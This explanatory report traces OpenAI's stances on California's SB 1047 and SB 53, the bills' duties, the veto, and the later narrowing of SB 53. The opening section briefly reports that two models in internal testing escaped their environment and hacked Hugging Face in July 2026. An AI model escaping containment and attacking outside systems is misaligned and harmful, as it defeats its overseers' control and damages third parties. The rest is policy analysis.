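# OpenAI's positions on California's AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024 to 2026

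## What the two bills required and who spoke for OpenAI

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI took three public positions on two California bills about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) and argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. In August 2025, while a narrower bill, SB 53, was before the legislature, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules once they had signed a federal agreement or a European code. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) connects the request to an incident that July, when two models in internal testing escaped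 their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A California bill needs a majority in both the Senate and the Assembly, and if the second house amends it, the first must vote again on the new text. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it, and the legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate passed it in May, and the Assembly amended it repeatedly over the summer, for the last time on 22 August according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Both houses approved that text by 29 August, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill's history on FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page ends with the veto back in the Senate, and the legislature never overrode it.

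### SB 1047 as the legislature passed it

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model also qualified if it was made by fine-tuning an existing covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the computing thresholds each year, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

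The bill's target was "critical harm", and the definition set a high bar:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

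Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a model, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy of the model under its own control. Companies that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would therefore not have had to switch off copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out the tests for critical harm, the safeguards, and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, who could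 demand the full version.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let third parties repeat the tests. The developer then had to take "reasonable care" to build in appropriate safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

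Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is what a careful person would do in the circumstances. A court judges the conduct afterward, and SB 1047 gave it four things to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The bill made these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a company that had followed its own protocol exactly would have had good evidence in its favor but no guaranteed defense.

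Several provisions would have let outsiders check on the developer. From 2026, it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit. A senior officer, at least at the level of chief technology officer, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. An incident counted even if no one was hurt, for example if a model's unprompted behavior or a critical failure of its controls had demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Employees could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation, even about a model too small for the rest of the bill to cover. The same protection covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The developer also had to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

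The Attorney General was mainly responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages and court orders. Developers faced heavy fines only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would be about $10 million and $30 million.

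SB 1047 would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. Members could not have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The Government Operations Agency would have needed the board's approval before its new thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance took effect, so parts of the regime would have changed from year to year without a new legislative vote.

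In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, Wiener called all this a "light touch", arguing that the largest companies had already made the same commitments voluntarily. That fairly describes the testing and the written protocols. It fits less well with the ban on release and the Attorney General's power to sue, since a company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces neither.

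### The working group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley. They published their final report on 17 June 2025. According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing a particular bill, and warned that evidence of weapons risks and of loss of control had grown since the March draft.

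Wiener already had a smaller AI bill, SB 53, under way. On 9 July 2025 he expanded it into a transparency measure based on the report, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Further amendments narrowed the bill before Newsom signed it on 29 September. The three leaders of the working group wrote that the law moved the state toward the principles in their report, in a statement included in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

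The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), keeps the figure of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) by the developer. Anyone who trains a model above that figure, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the obligations fall only on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold helps young companies, because a startup that raised enough money for a $100 million training run would have had the full set of duties under SB 1047 but has only a lighter set under SB 53 until its revenue passes the threshold.

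A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover risks from models used only internally, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

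Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, which may be the police instead of the Office. The list of reportable incidents mostly covers events that have already caused harm, a limit that became important in 2026.

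SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute. Only the Attorney General can seek fines, and only from large developers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

### A duty to prevent and a duty to disclose

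| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who bears the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Central duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
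| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Top fine for developers | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New oversight board | Board of Frontier Models | None |

The main difference between the bills is that SB 1047 would have required a developer to prevent harm, while SB 53 mainly requires it to disclose what it is doing about harm. Suppose a company's own tests show that a new model carries a serious risk of enabling a cyberattack on the power grid. SB 1047 would have barred the release if the risk was unreasonable, even if the company's protocol allowed it. Under SB 53, the company has to publish a summary of the finding and follow its framework, but it writes that framework itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy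 and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, states that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. Wiener's office also stressed that SB 53 created no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is also stricter than SB 1047 about paperwork in one respect. A large developer can be fined under SB 53 just for failing to publish its framework, while SB 1047 reserved its fines on developers for violations with serious consequences, except in cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

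### Four terms in the dispute

Both bills gave way to federal law wherever it preempted, or overrode, them, but there was no federal statute on frontier models when Newsom signed SB 53. In July 2025 the US Senate had rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, as the law firm O'Melveny noted in *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). SB 53 itself preempts new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

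A deemed-compliance rule, or safe harbor, treats a company as meeting one law because it has joined or met another framework. SB 53 contains a limited version of this. A developer that puts the required facts in a model's system card, the technical document companies already publish with a new model, does not have to write a separate transparency report. Another clause allows for equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. A safe harbor weakens a law less when the substitute closely matches the original.

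The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the federal body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. SB 1047, which used the institute's old name, required developers to consider its guidance and California's own guidance to be consistent with it.

The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. According to Wiener's office, companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency under the AI Act, while SB 53 requires them to publish their plans in less detail. This difference matters for any plan to let one system substitute for the other.

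### The people

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047. Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon* page lists policy, legal affairs and risk among his responsibilities. He worked as a software engineer before studying law at UC Berkeley.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, served in the Clinton White House and later ran policy at Airbnb. Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024) reported on 30 August 2024, nine days after Kwon's letter, that OpenAI had made him vice president of global policy. He had his current title by May 2026, when he argued in an interview for Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) that AI companies and government had become so interdependent that they might need a new public-private hybrid to manage them. OpenAI publishes its policy positions in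 the *Global Affairs* section of its newsroom, but the global affairs team set out the 2026 request on SB 53 in a LinkedIn post.

Wiener represented San Francisco in the state Senate throughout. In November 2026 he won the seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi is leaving, as CBS News reported in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). He will be able to vote on any federal bill that would preempt SB 53.

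## August 2024: Jason Kwon's letter against SB 1047

Jason Kwon signed the letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to Wiener on 21 August 2024, with copies to Newsom and the Assembly, which was about to vote on SB 1047. Wiener had heavily amended the bill six days before the letter in response to industry advice, but OpenAI still opposed it. He dropped a proposed state regulator called the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*.

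Kwon began by thanking Wiener's staff for several months of discussions and said he supported "the intent behind some of [the bill's] provisions", especially the aim that companies develop and deploy frontier systems safely. But he objected to a state writing the rules, arguing that federal policies, "rather than a patchwork of state laws", would foster innovation and put the United States in a position to lead on global standards.

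This is the patchwork argument, which holds that differing state laws burden developers without adding safety, so one national rule is better. Kwon named no state law that conflicted with SB 1047, and he would have struggled to find one, since the bill's safeguards were the first of their kind in the country, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. In August 2024 the patchwork was a prediction about what other states might do. Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo, pointed out in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that Congress could preempt California's law if it ever passed its own.

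### Weapons risks and scarce experts

Kwon's most developed argument concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He wanted federal bodies such as the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies to handle these risks, rather than California's Attorney General and the proposed Board of Frontier Models, because the federal bodies have technical expertise and can deal with the international consequences of a crisis. He argued that if states competed for the few people who understand these risks, every agency would have less expertise and policy would be fragmented. He also linked these risks to competition with China and to export controls, which are federal matters.

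Kwon's worry about federal expertise was reasonable in principle, but SB 1047 would probably have had only a small effect on it. The bill left testing to developers and audits to private firms, so the state would have needed only enough specialists to staff the board, write guidance and bring lawsuits. Developers would also have had to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, so California would have drawn on some of the expertise that Kwon wanted to protect.

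Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reports that Wiener's office answered the security argument by citing two national security experts, both former defense officials, who had publicly backed the bill. Their support shows that not everyone with defense experience shared Kwon's view, but it doesn't settle which level of government should regulate AI.

Two California Democrats in Congress made a stronger case for federal control than Kwon did. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that they had often defended California's laws against federal preemption, including its privacy laws and its special status under the Clean Air Act. They thought AI safety was different because the federal interest was substantial and only the federal government could negotiate international rules. They also doubted that a state law would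 work, because if California restricted the open release of a dangerous model, someone could publish it in another state and Californians could download it. They thought Congress would do better to control the physical tools that people need to make weapons.

### Whether companies would leave

Kwon predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead "California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He did not estimate how many would leave or say which provisions would cause them to. His support came from members of Congress, chiefly Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter of 7 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

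Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill covered any company that served Californians, wherever it was based. Wiener (2024) had already told Lofgren, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that moving a laboratory to Texas would change nothing unless the company also gave up all its business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy. He added that opponents had wrongly made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law. Saunders and Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "scare tactics" and wrote that it had issued the same warning about the EU's AI Act but no exodus had followed.

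These replies address relocation better than Lofgren's other possibility, that companies would withhold models from California. She had a recent example in Meta, which had decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe because of the rules there. A company could do the same in California, although it would lose a large market that includes many of its staff.

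The one sign that OpenAI was reconsidering its own plans was a Bloomberg report that it had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation in California. The report relied on one unnamed person, and pausing talks about office space is a much smaller step than leaving the state. Because SB 1047 was vetoed, no one found out how companies would have responded to it.

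### The federal efforts already under way

Kwon also argued that the federal government was already acting. He cited international declarations the Biden administration had joined, the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. He first described the voluntary commitments as coming before the order, but later as part of it.

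In Congress, Kwon wrote, lawmakers had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models". OpenAI had endorsed three bills:

- the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress
- the CREATE AI Act, which would widen access to computing and data for AI research
- the National Science Foundation AI Education Act, which would train more people to work with AI

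By OpenAI's own descriptions, none of the three would have required developers to test their models or withhold dangerous ones. They could have complemented SB 1047 but were poor substitutes for it. Saunders and Kokotajlo made this objection and added that the federal efforts did not protect whistleblowers.

Wiener's main answer was that Congress had a poor record of passing technology laws. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but said it had not done so and doubted that it would, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He said that on OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its privacy law and Californians would have no protection for their data. He had told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks.

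### What Kwon left to the states

Kwon wrote that states could still pass targeted laws on issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and could help build data centers and power plants. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said were regulated mainly by the federal government.

California was already doing much of what he suggested. Wiener told Lofgren that legislators had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills and that about 30 were still moving, including bills on election deepfakes and automated decision tools. He noted that a number of the technology companies that opposed SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills. The comparison with the internet also has a weakness, since California had passed its own data privacy and net neutrality laws when Congress did not act.

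### Did Kwon criticize the bill itself?

Wiener's best-known reply, as Silicon Republic quoted it, was that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Kwon objected to giving enforcement and compliance duties to the Attorney General's office and to creating the Board of Frontier Models.

Both objections, however, concern who would oversee developers. Kwon did not argue that a required test was impossible, that the "reasonable care" standard was too vague or that the fines were too high, and he proposed no amendment. Wiener was therefore right that OpenAI had not objected to the bill's main duties. But he overstated OpenAI's support when he said it had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", because Kwon had endorsed only the intent behind some of them.

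Anthropic (2024), a rival AI company also based in San Francisco, had taken a different approach on 23 July, telling the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only if legislators made a list of changes. It wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, let companies decide the contents of their safety protocols, and allow enforcement before any harm occurred only in a few cases, such as false statements about a protocol or an imminent catastrophe. Under its proposal, a poor protocol would count against a company in court if a catastrophe happened. Anthropic also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people dealing with it. SB 53 later adopted both the 15-day deadline and Anthropic's general approach to safety protocols.

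The legislature accepted some of these requests. On the day Kwon wrote to Wiener, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). He said the company was not certain of this, and he did not endorse the bill. He still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that the rules for auditors were ambiguous, but he thought companies like his could manage the burden of compliance.

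Amodei also addressed the central question of Kwon's letter, writing that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle catastrophic risks, but that he feared Congress would not act in time. He expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years. Kwon did not say when he expected a federal law, so a state that followed his advice would have had to wait for an unknown period.

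### Opponents who did attack the provisions

Some of the bill's other opponents gave more specific reasons than OpenAI. Lofgren argued in her letter of 7 August that the science of AI safety was too young to support legal duties. Developers' liability would depend on tests of whether a model might cause a critical harm, she argued, but no standardized tests could show this with confidence. She thought the bill neglected existing harms, such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. She also feared that liability for what other people did with their models would lead developers to stop publishing the weights, which would hurt the small firms that build on those models.

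Wiener had a good answer to her objection that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. He replied that the shutdown duty ended once a copy left the developer's possession. He answered her complaint about the immature science by arguing that the bill could incorporate new federal guidance and industry practice as they appeared, and that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act. That answers the charge that the law would soon be out of date, but it helps less with a company's problem of deciding today how much testing a court will later find reasonable.

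Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's whistleblower protections and acknowledged that the August amendments had improved it, but they still thought it lacked a sound basis in evidence. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also made the patchwork argument in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), but tied it to open-source models, which many people modify and pass on. The Chamber feared that new rules would deter small businesses from using these models to compete with larger companies.

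### Dissent from inside the companies

William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of its policy staff, had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. In a letter to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature dated 22 August, they called OpenAI's opposition to the bill disappointing but unsurprising. They alleged that the company had made departing staff give up the right to criticize it or risk losing millions of dollars in equity, and that GPT-4 had gone into use in India in breach of internal safety procedures.

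Their main charge was that OpenAI was inconsistent. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called for AI regulation in testimony to Congress, but they said that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". OpenAI could fairly answer that Altman had been asking for federal regulation, as Kwon was. The charge is harder to dismiss on the content of the rules. Wiener noted that Altman had recommended government licensing of advanced models, which SB 1047 did not require. Someone who accepts licensing has little reason to object to a duty to test and take reasonable care as excessive.

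Saunders and Kokotajlo, like Wiener, argued that the bill mostly turned existing voluntary commitments into law. They pointed to commitments OpenAI and other developers had made to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider (*Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2024) that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter. Kwon had written the letter before the two men made their criticisms, so it did not explain why commitments OpenAI had accepted voluntarily should not become binding.

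On 9 September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, including wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such risks. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI. The signers were a small fraction of the workforce at these companies, so the statement is weak evidence of what employees generally thought. It is better evidence that such testing was feasible, since some of the signers had done this kind of work.

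### The votes and the veto

Kwon's letter did not stop the bill in the legislature. The Assembly passed it 49-15 and the Senate approved the amended text 29-9, according to two releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* and an earlier one on the Assembly vote. Bustamante gives slightly different counts of 48-16 and 30-9, and KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* put the Assembly vote at 41-16 soon after it took place. The Senate had passed the earlier version 32-1 in May, so opposition there had grown over the summer even though the bill had become milder.

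Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, mostly for two reasons that Kwon had not given. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, and the public could gain "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and so would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

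Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but he disagreed with its central argument. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He shared Kwon's concern for innovation and also pointed to the work of the AI Safety Institute, but he did not predict that companies would leave.

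Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not offered this input while there was still time to amend it. Newsom had objected to size thresholds, but a year later he signed SB 53, which kept SB 1047's computing threshold.

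### What became of the federal efforts

Lofgren welcomed the veto, saying that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Within four months, the main federal efforts Kwon had relied on had stalled or ended.

S. 4178 had won bipartisan support in the Senate's commerce committee. The committee sent it to the full Senate on 18 December 2024, and FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) records no vote by either chamber after that. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025.

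Biden's executive order went further than the voluntary commitments by requiring developers to report safety test results to the federal government for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but the AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, CAISI. Kwon had asked California to defer to a federal system based largely on executive action, which a new president could undo without a vote in Congress.

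## 2025: the request that federal or EU commitments count as compliance

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect it from state AI laws. The request was part of the proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan that Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane (2025) suggested that AI companies give the federal government information about their models and access for testing in return for relief from the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The Commerce Department would oversee the arrangement, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute.

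Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that joined would get liability protection, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. Lehane gave the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such a rule. Participants would also get classified threat intelligence and an easier route to government contracts. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.

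This plan would have removed binding state laws without placing any binding duties on the companies. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, noted that the framework would set no rules and that the administration had gutted the AI Safety Institute through mass firings. He also thought the industry had good reason to fear a patchwork of state laws, because many of the bills overlapped. Texas and California, for example, were both considering bills on discrimination by AI systems.

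After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July, Lehane made a similar request to Newsom. California could exempt companies from its own rules without action by Congress.

### The letter of 11 August

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to consider frontier developers "compliant with its state requirements when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code of Practice, or when they enter a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. He did not name SB 53, which was then before the Assembly.

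OpenAI was already close to meeting both conditions. Lehane wrote that the company had announced the week before that it intended to sign the Code, and that it had formally committed to work with CAISI to evaluate its models' national security capabilities. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) repeated the request and said it had signed the Code. OpenAI would therefore have counted as compliant without doing anything more.

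Lehane's main reason was duplication. He wrote that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". This was in tension with his March submission, where he had listed state laws modeled on EU regulation among China's advantages over the United States. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI objected to having several sets of rules and not to what the rules required. But since OpenAI had volunteered to follow the European rules, it couldn't easily argue that similar ones in California would be too burdensome.

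His second reason was that federal and European bodies had the expertise to carry out tests that a state could not, especially tests that need sensitive information and knowledge of national security. That is probably right, but neither SB 53 nor SB 1047 required California to test anything.

Lehane also wanted the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily afford. SB 53 already applied most of its requirements only to companies above a revenue threshold, which legislators soon raised. OpenAI conceded in its post that large firms "can absorb those costs", which supports exempting startups but not OpenAI. When OpenAI asked for stricter rules a year later, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) used the argument about burdens on small developers against the company.

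In the letter, OpenAI also warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 law that requires environmental reviews of development projects, and OpenAI's post blamed it for making housing dramatically harder to build. The Substack writer nomadsvagabonds replied in *The Safe Harbor Trap* (2025) that SB 53 had no comparable review process and no way to block individual projects. The comparison would have suited SB 1047 better, since that bill could have stopped a release.

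Finally, Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if their American competitors had to. The same argument applies to almost any American regulation that is hard to enforce abroad, including the federal rules OpenAI said it preferred. Its strength depends on how burdensome the rules are, and SB 53's burden was modest because OpenAI and its main competitors already published safety frameworks.

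### What California could still have enforced

Suppose a large developer has signed both the EU Code and an agreement with CAISI, and California has adopted Lehane's proposal as he worded it. SB 53's main duties would then have worked as follows:

- **Safety framework.** SB 53 requires the developer to publish its framework and follow it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for a published summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If the developer published nothing, or broke its own framework, California could not fine it.
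- **Reports on new models.** The Code puts the same condition on publishing summaries of its model reports, and a CAISI evaluation can stay secret. Californians could lose the risk summaries that SB 53 guarantees them.
- **Risks from internal use.** The developer could stop sending the state its regular summaries of risks from models used only inside the company.
- **Critical safety incidents.** The developer would not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services. California would depend on federal or European officials to pass on anything they learned.
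- **False statements.** The Attorney General could not use SB 53's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and would have to rely on general laws against deception.
- **Whistleblowers.** Lehane wrote of "state requirements" without listing any exceptions. Read literally, that covers SB 53's protections for safety staff, who would fall back on the state's general whistleblower law. A narrower reading, limited to the rules on model safety, would leave the protections in place.

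On the literal reading, California could check only whether the developer had signed the Code, and could not act if the developer then ignored it. This is the proposal's most serious flaw. The European Commission decides whether to pursue a company that breaks its promise to follow the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not begin enforcement until 2 August 2026. SB 53 took effect seven months earlier, so California would at first have deferred to a regulator that could not yet act.

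The EU's rules also apply only to models that companies offer in Europe, so a developer could sign the Code, keep a model out of the European market and release it in California. Meta had already kept its multimodal models out of Europe.

The CAISI agreement would have been an even weaker substitute. Nomadsvagabonds pointed out that these agreements are voluntary, made separately with each company and focused on national security, and that California cannot enforce them. A company that allowed a few tests for weapons risks would have met Lehane's condition even if it had no safety framework.

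In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). Under SB 53, the Attorney General can investigate such a claim and seek a fine. Lehane's proposal would have treated OpenAI as compliant because it had signed a federal or EU commitment, whether or not the allegation was true.

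### The case for the proposal

The proposal had more in its favor than these gaps suggest. The Code's safety chapter is demanding, and CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. SB 53 sets no specific standards for a company's safety framework. The EU also presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer that followed the Code might therefore do more safety work than SB 53 requires, and a second set of documents for California would mainly make more information public.

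The patchwork argument was also stronger than when Kwon made it in 2024. New York's legislature had passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's decision. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have given companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. A company could have met both deadlines by meeting the shorter one, but it would still have had to work out whether each law required it to report a given incident.

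Even Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that federal rules would be better, but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for them. Amodei had told Newsom much the same in 2024. Anthropic also warned that without a legal requirement, companies might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. That risk is a serious problem for a plan that relies on voluntary agreements. Senator Scott Wiener's office repeated its 2024 argument about turning voluntary commitments into law, adding that this would create "a level playing field".

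Lehane also had a reasonable point about incentives. If signing a federal agreement spared companies some state paperwork, more of them might let CAISI test their models. His letter was an opening proposal rather than draft legislation, and he offered to discuss it with Newsom's staff, who could have added conditions.

Nomadsvagabonds distinguished harmonization, in which governments align their definitions and cut repeated paperwork but keep their own enforcement powers, from substitution, in which one framework replaces another. Lehane described his proposal as harmonization, but his wording amounted to substitution. The arguments in its favor support letting a company reuse its European documents in California, or accepting compliance with an equivalent rule, but not treating a signature as proof of compliance.

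### How legislators narrowed SB 53

Legislators weakened SB 53 considerably in late August and early September. The committee's analysis of 11 September listed the changes made since it had first approved the bill, including these:

- They removed a requirement for yearly independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million.
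- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers and auditors uncovered.
- They made companies' assessments of internally used models confidential.
- They took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. The state's Department of Technology would make recommendations to the legislature instead.

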